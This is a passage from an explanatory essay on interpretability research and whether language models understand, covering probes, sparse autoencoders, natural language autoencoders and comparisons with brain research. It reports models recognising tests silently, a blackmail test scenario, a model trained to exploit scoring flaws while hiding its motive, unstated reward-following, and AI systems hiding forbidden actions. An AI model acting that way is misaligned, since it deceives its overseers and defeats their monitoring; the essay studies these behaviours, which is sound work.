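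Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think explains conscious access in people. According to this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously. We become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of these systems at once, so that we can talk about it and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, and their colleagues call the discovery a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They liken it to Karvonen's 2024 discovery of an encoding of the chessboard in a model trained only on written games.

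Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals round in loops, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. Claude has no body and does not form lasting memories of its conversations. In people, a stimulus enters consciousness suddenly or not at all, and Dehaene and Naccache thought the first draft had not shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model artificial mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions, but from about a third of the way through they settled on one country or the other.

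Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, mostly from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected system, since each might become available by its own mechanism. No one has shown, either, that the rest of the model consists of the specialised systems the theory describes. They consider the work the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has yet found in language models, but remain highly uncertain whether the models have any experiences.

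### Which kinds of understanding these findings support

Behavioural tests alone can establish competent use, so the experiments add most to the case for inner grasp. The addition network uses a general principle to add, which puts it on the highest of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers for that one task. Haiku connects facts about Dallas and Texas, and Sonnet 4.5 uses the same representation of France to answer different kinds of question. However, the experiments don't test whether a model grasps why a method works or notices where it stops applying. The taxi network shows that a system can do badly at this while answering ordinary questions well.

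The evidence that models can explain their answers is weaker. The same swap can change both what Sonnet 4.5 says and how it reasons, so its reports can draw on representations it also uses to reason. But much of its processing never enters the J-space, and Haiku describes adding numbers by a method it does not use. None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything when it reaches an answer. Dehaene and Naccache would see less of a gap between conscious access and feeling, because they think conscious access is all there is to consciousness.

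These findings also weaken step 1 of the sceptical argument. Nobody can fully explain how Haiku works, but we know enough about its answer to the Dallas question to reject the claim that the model merely repeated a memorised association. This evidence would not persuade someone who holds, like Searle, that no program can understand anything. But nobody has traced how models produce most of what they write.

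When researchers have traced a model's mechanisms, they have often found sound and shallow ones in the same model, as Beckmann and Queloz expected. The addition network had both a table of answers and a method for calculating them. Haiku can answer a question about a person because the name is familiar, even when it knows nothing about them. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first identifies the state, but it also has a shortcut that skips this step. The question of whether Haiku understands geography may therefore have no single answer, even for one sentence about Dallas.

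Knowing about both routes helps us choose better questions. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so the shortcut could give the right answer without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Few texts mention Austin together with a small town in the Texas Panhandle. If Haiku can name the capital of the state that contains such a town, it has probably connected the town with Texas and Texas with Austin. That answer is therefore better evidence of understanding than the one about Dallas.

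## How far readings of a network's internals can be trusted

The claim that Haiku infers Austin from Dallas through an intermediate step representing Texas depends on researchers having identified its features correctly, and methods for reading complicated systems can go wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional scenes, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance. If 1,000 unrelated spots each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass.

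In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, and even some experiments that intervene on activations, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation that credits it with a learned concept or method must be wrong.

### Information that a network does not use

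A network's activations contain a great deal of information about its input, but the network may use very little of it. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A probe might be able to tell from the activations whether a review names the director, because the activations are computed from the review's words, but the network may not use this information at all. The same can happen in a network with random weights, because different inputs usually still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to recover the information from them.

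We can also mistakenly credit the network with something the probe learned in training. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With 2,880 activations, even this probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 2,881 sentences, including labels chosen by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore test probes on new sentences, where a probe trained on coin tosses will be right only half the time. But success on new sentences shows only that the activations contain the information.

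To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's output changes, as Li and colleagues did when they altered one disc in a network's internal representation of an Othello board. It also helps to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does just as well on the copy, its success is weak evidence about what the original network learned.

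### Features from models that have learned nothing

Researchers who don't know in advance what to look for often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few features from a long list. If h is the vector, the autoencoder computes a strength z for every feature and then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts the directions to bring ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping all but a few of the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to say what it stands for. The readable model that Lindsey and colleagues trained to imitate Haiku uses a related method.

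In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what the method finds in networks that have learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies in which they had replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input vector had numbers, and only 32 features could be active at once.

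A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the researchers gave Llama passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model they tested, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

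The descriptions of features in the random models had a real basis. The token "bridge" always enters a model as the same vector, and random weights turn it into similar activations each time. The random model therefore has a feature that responds to "bridge", and Llama can easily describe it. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

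Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there stood for more abstract things, whereas in the random models features stayed close to single tokens. So finding a feature for the word "bridge" is little evidence of what a model has learned. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under several descriptions and in several languages is much better evidence, because random weights are unlikely to produce one.

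Autoencoders also leave out information that evidently matters to a model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the best reconstructions then available would usually make it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old, but the same check applies to any newer method.

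### Several explanations that fit

Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. You can work out whether the light is on by checking whether at least one switch is up and whether both are. The light is on if the first is true and the second is false. You can also check whether only the bottom switch is up and whether only the top one is. The light is on if either is true. Both methods give the right answer in all four cases, but they go through different steps.

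Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on problems of this kind. One had only two layers of three neurons each between input and output, so they could check every possible group of neurons. They tried both main ways of looking for mechanisms.

One way to read a network's internals is to look for a circuit that gives the right outputs without the rest of the network, and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they found several consistent interpretations of the same circuit. The other way is to start with a method the network might be using and look for neurons that match its steps. Researchers test a match by changing those neurons and checking whether the output changes as the method predicts. When Méloux and colleagues tried just two such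 methods for the switch problem, both passed this test perfectly, and each matched more than one set of neurons.

So interventions don't guarantee a single answer. This problem is worse if researchers may match an algorithm's steps to a network's activations in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter and colleagues, warns that almost any algorithm can then be matched to almost any network.

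A network could have different activations for every city and a memorised state capital to give as the answer for each, without ever working out which state a city is in. Someone who claims that it does work out the state could use a mapping that identifies "Dallas" from the activations and then finds "Texas" in the mapping's own list. To "change the state to California", they would replace all the activations for Dallas with those for Oakland. The network would then answer "Sacramento", as the claim predicts, even though the link between cities and states is in the mapping and not in the network.

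Most researchers avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, in which each piece of information corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Such a mapping cannot store a list of cities. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some things in other ways, and a method that looks only for directions may miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because allowing more complicated mappings may detect more of what a network represents, but the results may be weaker evidence.

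### Narrowing the choice

The switch problem has only four possible inputs, so an explanation that fits all four leaves nothing new to predict. A language model can receive an unlimited number of inputs, which gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail. If a wrong explanation has an even chance of getting each of 20 independent yes-or-no predictions right, its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million.

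That figure is reassuring only if the researchers chose the explanation before they saw the results. If they tried a million explanations on the same 20 cases, we should expect about one to pass by luck, and they would need to test that one on new cases. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues similarly recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating how uncertain it is and comparing it with specific alternatives.

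The Dallas experiment does fairly well by this standard. The imaginary mapping replaced one city with the other, whereas the researchers swapped only the features for the state, and Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Anyone who thinks Haiku doesn't use Texas as an intermediate step needs a different explanation for that answer.

It also matters what the surviving explanations disagree about. We may not know whether a network adds by the clock method or the pizza method, but neither uses a table of memorised sums. Méloux and colleagues mention a practical view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control a network. They add that people who want an explanation to give them a sense of understanding may insist on a single one. We often need much less than a single explanation to judge whether a model relies on memorised answers.

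### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that describes a language model's activations in readable text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They made two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector.

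Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The researchers measure success by

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h is an activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the paragraphs carry much of the information in the activations but not all of it.

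The text could get a high score without being true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers reordered the paragraphs, reworded them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Readable text can still be wrong about the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, explains that the researchers couldn't check the text directly because they don't know what an activation encodes, so they looked for predictions they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's text kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had concluded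 that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

The researchers also edited the text and used it to change what the model wrote. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot, the verbaliser's text suggested that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit and related words to a mouse and its equivalents throughout the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, usually giving a line that ended in "mouse" or "house", but some of the lines were very odd.

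The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to say it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the text described a reason for the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

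### Whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in an invented company, where it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and the reasons it gave never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

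To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 tests, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. They ran the verbaliser on 50 random tokens from each response, and another model judged whether each resulting text referred to a test. If any of the 50 texts did, they counted the response as showing recognition. Two of the researchers also judged 186 texts and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time.

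That rule makes false alarms likely. If each text had a one in a thousand chance of mistakenly mentioning a test, about 5% of responses would count, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The researchers therefore needed to compare the tests with ordinary use. Two of 50 ordinary programming sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of the 16 tests, more than 5% of responses showed recognition, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it.

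They checked the result in two further ways. First, they measured how the model's activations typically differed between when it was told that it was in a test and when it was not told. Adding this difference to the activations made recognition more common on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it made recognition less common. Second, they rewrote the questions in 11 tests to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to know what it was. Recognition fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the drops were small enough to be chance.

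Together these results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 often registered signs of a test without saying so, but weaker evidence about what it concluded from them. The judge counted a reference to "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions), but a person can notice that a question sounds like an exam question without deciding that she is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the percentages are useful only for comparison, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

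The verbaliser also produces false claims. Given a passage about Korean history, it produced the claim that the passage cited a particular royal chronicle, which it didn't. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. Longer training did not noticeably reduce the false claims. The researchers could measure only errors about the passage, which they could check by reading it, so they don't know how often the verbaliser is wrong about the model's internal processing.

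The verbaliser's training gives us a reason to expect such errors. Before the main training, the researchers taught it with summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. The verbaliser therefore started out by producing plausible guesses. It is also a large language model, and nobody can fully explain how it arrives at its text. It can still be useful, just as Pfungst's findings about Clever Hans are useful even though we don't know how his brain produced them, but we have to judge it by whether its claims pass independent checks, as the Russian example did.

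### How much anyone has explained

We can't tell from a few successful experiments how much of a model we could explain if we kept going. For years, many researchers thought that superposition would make it very hard to explain much of a model. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation.

A network with two neurons, for example, could represent three things by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first thing is present, the activations are (1, 0). To read how strongly each thing is present, we multiply each activation by the matching number in that thing's direction and add the results, which gives 1 for the first and −0.5 for the others. The network can treat negative readings as zero. If all three are present at once, they cancel out, so this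 works only for things that rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation is 1 for one thing and −0.5 for the other two, so it has no clear meaning by itself. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the three directions.

The best-known sign of superposition was a neuron in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped publish some of the early evidence, now thinks he misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he says the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata says InceptionV1's later layers were hard to interpret mostly because of a flawed design and poor tools. When he improved the design but kept the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

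Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights. He treats each neuron as two halves, one for positive outputs and one for negative. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

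Cammarata thinks a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of things often has one job that has grown. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He accepts that his percentages depend on judgements about whether such a neuron has one job or two and whether its weak responses count, and he offers them only as a rough guide.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic tests. The team works at the startup Goodfire and includes Cammarata. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its average penalty for errors in predicting text by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95%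 accuracy.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates it, and the model is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the model will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Random text is also an easy comparison, because the description "bridges" would do well against it even if the neuron responded only to suspension bridges. In a more demanding test, the researchers wrote new text from the descriptions. Their text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be very unlikely if the descriptions were badly wrong. They still found some neurons that respond to a mix of unrelated things.

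A large model can be hard to explain even if its neurons are clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token, which leaves more to explain in each prediction.

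Other researchers have broader doubts. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Potts's first complaint was fairer in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their tests. His second still has force, because a list of what neurons respond to doesn't explain how they combine to prove a theorem.

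Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% may be compatible, since they needn't measure the same thing. Suppose an answer depends on 100 neurons and we have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one. The chance that we understand all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. There is no agreed unit for how much of a model we understand, so we shouldn't rely much on either percentage alone. As testingthewaters points out, we also don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are secret.

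### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. They now choose practical problems relevant to making advanced AI safe, prefer those their team is well placed to solve, and measure their progress with experiments. They think this approach has already shown more promise. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic's researchers had changed the model's activations to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test. This did not require a full account of how the model worked.

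Anthropic's own team gave more urgent reasons a year later. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

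These decisions suggest that a full explanation of a large model is a long way off, but they don't show that it is impossible. Both teams were deciding how best to spend the next year or two, and a full explanation could be feasible but still take too long to help with models people are using now.

### What a failed search shows

An incomplete method can establish that a mechanism is present much more easily than it can establish that one is absent. Suppose a method finds a certain kind of mechanism in 25% of the cases where it exists, and wrongly reports one in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. If we start at even odds that the mechanism exists, a positive result raises them to 25 to 1. A negative result lowers them only to 0.75/0.99, or about 3 to 4, so we learn almost nothing from it.

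Researchers used a natural language autoencoder to read Opus 4.6's internals during the blackmail test. The model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the verbaliser's text often didn't mention this, even at tokens next to the remark. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but sampling can't explain the misses at those neighbouring tokens. From the verbaliser's text alone, we would have underestimated how often the model suspected a test.

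What researchers find can also depend on which layer they examine. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had been given invented research about 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, and had learned to act on 47 of them while hiding its reasons. Descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive of exploiting the scoring system, and sometimes even named the invented research. Descriptions from one trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but never the motive. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature for chocolate in recipes but did not find the motive.

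Better tools can also find what earlier ones missed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens by discarding noisy data, and the new version more reliably shows the unstated steps in a model's reasoning. So if researchers look inside language models and find no grasp of geometry, for example, that is weak evidence that there is none. If they trace a shortcut that accounts for a model's answers, they can reasonably cite it as evidence, because it is a positive finding about how the model gets those answers.

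A failed search for a mechanism is more informative when we know how reliable the method is. Researchers can measure this by planting a mechanism in a model, as they did with the hidden motive, and counting how often the method detects it. Suppose a method finds planted mechanisms 95% of the time and wrongly reports one in 1% of models that have none. If we thought a mechanism was equally likely to be present or absent, a negative result would make the odds about 20 to 1 that it is absent. This assumes that planted mechanisms are about as easy to find as natural ones, which may be false.

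In a very small network, researchers can sometimes check everything. When Nanda and colleagues removed all but the five circles that their addition network used, the network did slightly better. This gave them good reason to think that it no longer relied on any other method for those sums. Nobody can yet check a large language model this completely.

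## How the opacity of the human brain compares

Neuroscientists are much further from checking a human brain this completely. They can't switch off all but a few of a pupil's circuits and see whether she can still add. The brain is unexplained too, as critics of the sceptical argument point out, but researchers study brains and language models under very different conditions.

### What researchers can record, repeat and change

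| | A language model with public weights | A living human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every activation | Averages over large groups of neurons, or single neurons in a few patients who need electrodes for medical reasons |
| Repeating | The same input from the same starting point, any number of times | Never from quite the same starting point, because each trial leaves traces |
| Copying | As many identical copies as the hardware allows | None |
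| Editing | Any weight or activation, and the change is reversible | Drugs, electrical or magnetic stimulation, and accidental injuries |
| History | Every stage of training, if the developer saves it | The broad course of evolution and of childhood |
| Background knowledge | A few years of research on models that keep changing | More than a century of research on brains that are much alike |

Researchers have far better access to the inside of a model than to the inside of a human brain, but only if they have the model's weights. Dehaene and Naccache call an experiment like the one that swapped Spanish for French inside Claude "a dream for neuroscientists".

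Neuroscientists have much more background knowledge than researchers who study language models. Doctors have known since the nineteenth century that damage to certain areas on the left side of the brain often impairs speech, and what they learn from one patient usually helps with the next. Psychologists know roughly the order in which children acquire abilities, and biologists can compare our brains with those of related species. A researcher who finds a feature for France in one language model has some idea of what to look for in another, but still has to find it there.

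### Access without explanation

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete diagram of the connections between them. They have since recorded the activity of much of the worm's nervous system as it crawls, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour.

One reason is that the diagram leaves a lot out. It shows that one neuron connects to another, but not whether a signal from the first makes the second more or less active. If biologists knew everything about a circuit except this fact for 20 of its connections, about a million (2²⁰) circuits would still be possible. A language model's weights include this information, since each has a sign and a size. So biologists might understand the worm if they had data as good as that.

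Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and used this to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

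The researchers began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of about as many others made no difference. Another 186 each stopped just one game, but the chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. If only Donkey Kong happened to subtract one number from another as it started up, breaking a transistor needed for subtraction would stop only that game, even though subtraction is not specific to Donkey Kong.

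The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed was directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain. The methods did find some real features, including the clock signal that keeps the chip's parts in step. But none of them revealed the basic cycle that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

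Jonas and Kording agree that brains are slower than chips, do far more things at once and have much more complicated parts, but they argue that most of the differences between the two should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and the chip does exactly the same thing every time. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to expect it to do better on a brain.

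A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, has a better version of the objection. Engineers designed the chip in separate layers so that game programmers and transistor designers needn't think about each other's work. We should therefore expect a transistor's activity to reveal little about the game. Evolution and learning have no such layers. They can improve what a brain does only by gradually changing its neurons and connections, which seems to tie the parts more closely to the things the animal deals with. Some people, for example, have neurons that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Training also changes a language model gradually, which may be why researchers have found so many recognisable features in models with much the same methods that failed on the chip.

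This is a good reason to be less pessimistic about understanding brains and models than the chip experiment might suggest. But finding a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston doesn't explain how people follow the plot of a film. The essay accepts this, and concludes that whether we understand brains or language models depends on what we mean by understanding them, but that the answer is probably the same for both.

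The chip experiment shows that complete access to a system is not enough to explain it. Jonas and Kording had every transistor's state and could change any of them, but they didn't know what to look for. They say that if they had known the chip contained circuits for adding, they could have searched for them. Nanda and colleagues had an advantage with their small network because they knew the mathematics of adding on a clock. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to summarise a contract or comfort a friend, so having all the weights of a model that can do these things helps us less.

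### Patients who understood but could not respond

Brain research has nevertheless corrected some judgements about whether a person understands. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state after a road accident. She was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. Owen's team scanned her brain while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through her house. An area involved in planning movements became active when she was asked to imagine tennis, and areas involved in finding one's way became active when she was asked to imagine the house. Healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions had the same patterns of activity.

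The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of large groups of neurons. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that the first large study using this method found such responses in about 10% of patients with her diagnosis.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 patients at six centres. In bedside examinations, 241 of them had neither followed a command nor said anything intelligible. The researchers asked patients to do things such as imagine opening and closing a hand, and looked for a brain response with a scanner or scalp electrodes. They detected a response in 60 of the 241 patients (25%).

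Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if the tests gave a false alarm for one patient in 20, only about 12 of the 241 would have seemed to respond. A brief, automatic reaction to a word like "tennis" would not be enough to count as a response either, because the tasks required patients to keep going for minutes. However, the 25% is not a reliable estimate for all such patients, since the proportion varied from 2% to 45% between centres and many patients had survived long enough to reach a specialised hospital.

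The researchers could interpret these measurements because they had first given the tasks to healthy volunteers. Nobody doubted that the volunteers understood the instruction to imagine opening a hand, and between 70% and 100% of them, depending on the study, produced a detectable response. A similar response in a patient was therefore good evidence that she understood the instruction too. The inference also depended on the patient's brain having the same parts as the volunteers' brains, with much the same functions.

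Researchers did not need to know how a brain turns the sound of a sentence into an intention to follow it, so these cases count against step 2 of the sceptical argument, which requires such knowledge. They also count against relying on behaviour alone, because the bedside examination had missed evidence of understanding. But the researchers still depended on behaviour, because they knew which brain activity to look for only from recordings of people whose understanding was obvious from what they said and did.

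The tests were much worse at showing that a patient did not understand. Another 112 patients could visibly follow commands or answer simple questions, yet the tests detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). Suppose the tests are equally likely to detect understanding in a patient who can't move, and never give a false positive. If the odds that she understands start at even, a negative result lowers them only to 0.62 to 1, or about 3 to 5.

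### What could serve as a reference for a model

To interpret a language model's internal activity in the same way, researchers would need examples in which everyone agrees that a model understands. No such examples exist, because people disagree about whether any model understands. Researchers also can't look for the healthy volunteers' pattern in a language model, because it has no area for planning movements.

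Researchers can find a reference case for an ability more specific than understanding. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created one for recognizing tests by telling Claude Opus 4.6 that it was in a test. Networks with random weights can serve as reference cases in which the ability is absent.

A reference for inner grasp would be harder to find, but researchers could start with problems such as the invented calendar with nine-day weeks. Suppose a model solves some types of problem however testers reword them or change the numbers, but solves others only in their familiar form. Researchers could look for a difference in the model's activations between these two groups and check whether it predicts which new types of problem the model will solve reliably. If it did, they could use it on problems where answers alone don't show whether the model has a general method.

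This would be useful, but like the brain scans it would rest on behaviour, so it would not persuade Searle. Researchers would also have to repeat the work for each new model, whereas a pattern found in healthy volunteers in Cambridge can be used on a patient in New York.

### How well people know their own minds

We can also ask a person how she reached an answer, but psychologists have found that people's reports of their own reasoning are less reliable than they seem. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher thought processes. People were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, of how they had responded, or that the stimulus had affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what causes such behaviour,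 as an onlooker could.

A well-known experiment from 2005 seems to show people doing this. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People pointed out the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, some participants gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

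More recent work suggests that people may notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the wrong one afterwards. The participants mentioned the error in 56% of these trials. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been switched, participants correctly identified 84% of them and rarely picked any that had not been switched. Their pupils also widened when they saw a wrong picture, even if they didn't mention it. Ten people never mentioned an error during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they had thought the errors were part of the experiment.

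So failing to mention a switch doesn't prove that someone missed it. More of Johansson's participants may have been fooled, though, because they watched what seemed to be their chosen photograph being handed to them, whereas these people had five seconds to look at each picture on a screen. Eight of the ten people who didn't mention the switch also admitted giving reasons for the picture in front of them. They apparently knew they hadn't chosen it, but could still give a plausible explanation for choosing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of what people said about switched and unswitched choices. It found few systematic differences in the language, so we can't tell whether an explanation is true from how it sounds.

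Some introspective reports are less doubtful than others. Dehaene and Naccache think that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. A woman doing long division can say which digit she has reached and what she is carrying, but not how she recalled that seven eights are 56 or how she recognised the handwriting on the page.

### Haiku's account of how it adds

By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku should be able to describe how it adds 36 and 59 if it does so step by step. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens to get 95. But Anthropic found that it adds by two paths at once. One path estimates the answer, here at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number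 nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same features at work in the conversation in which Haiku said it had carried the 1.

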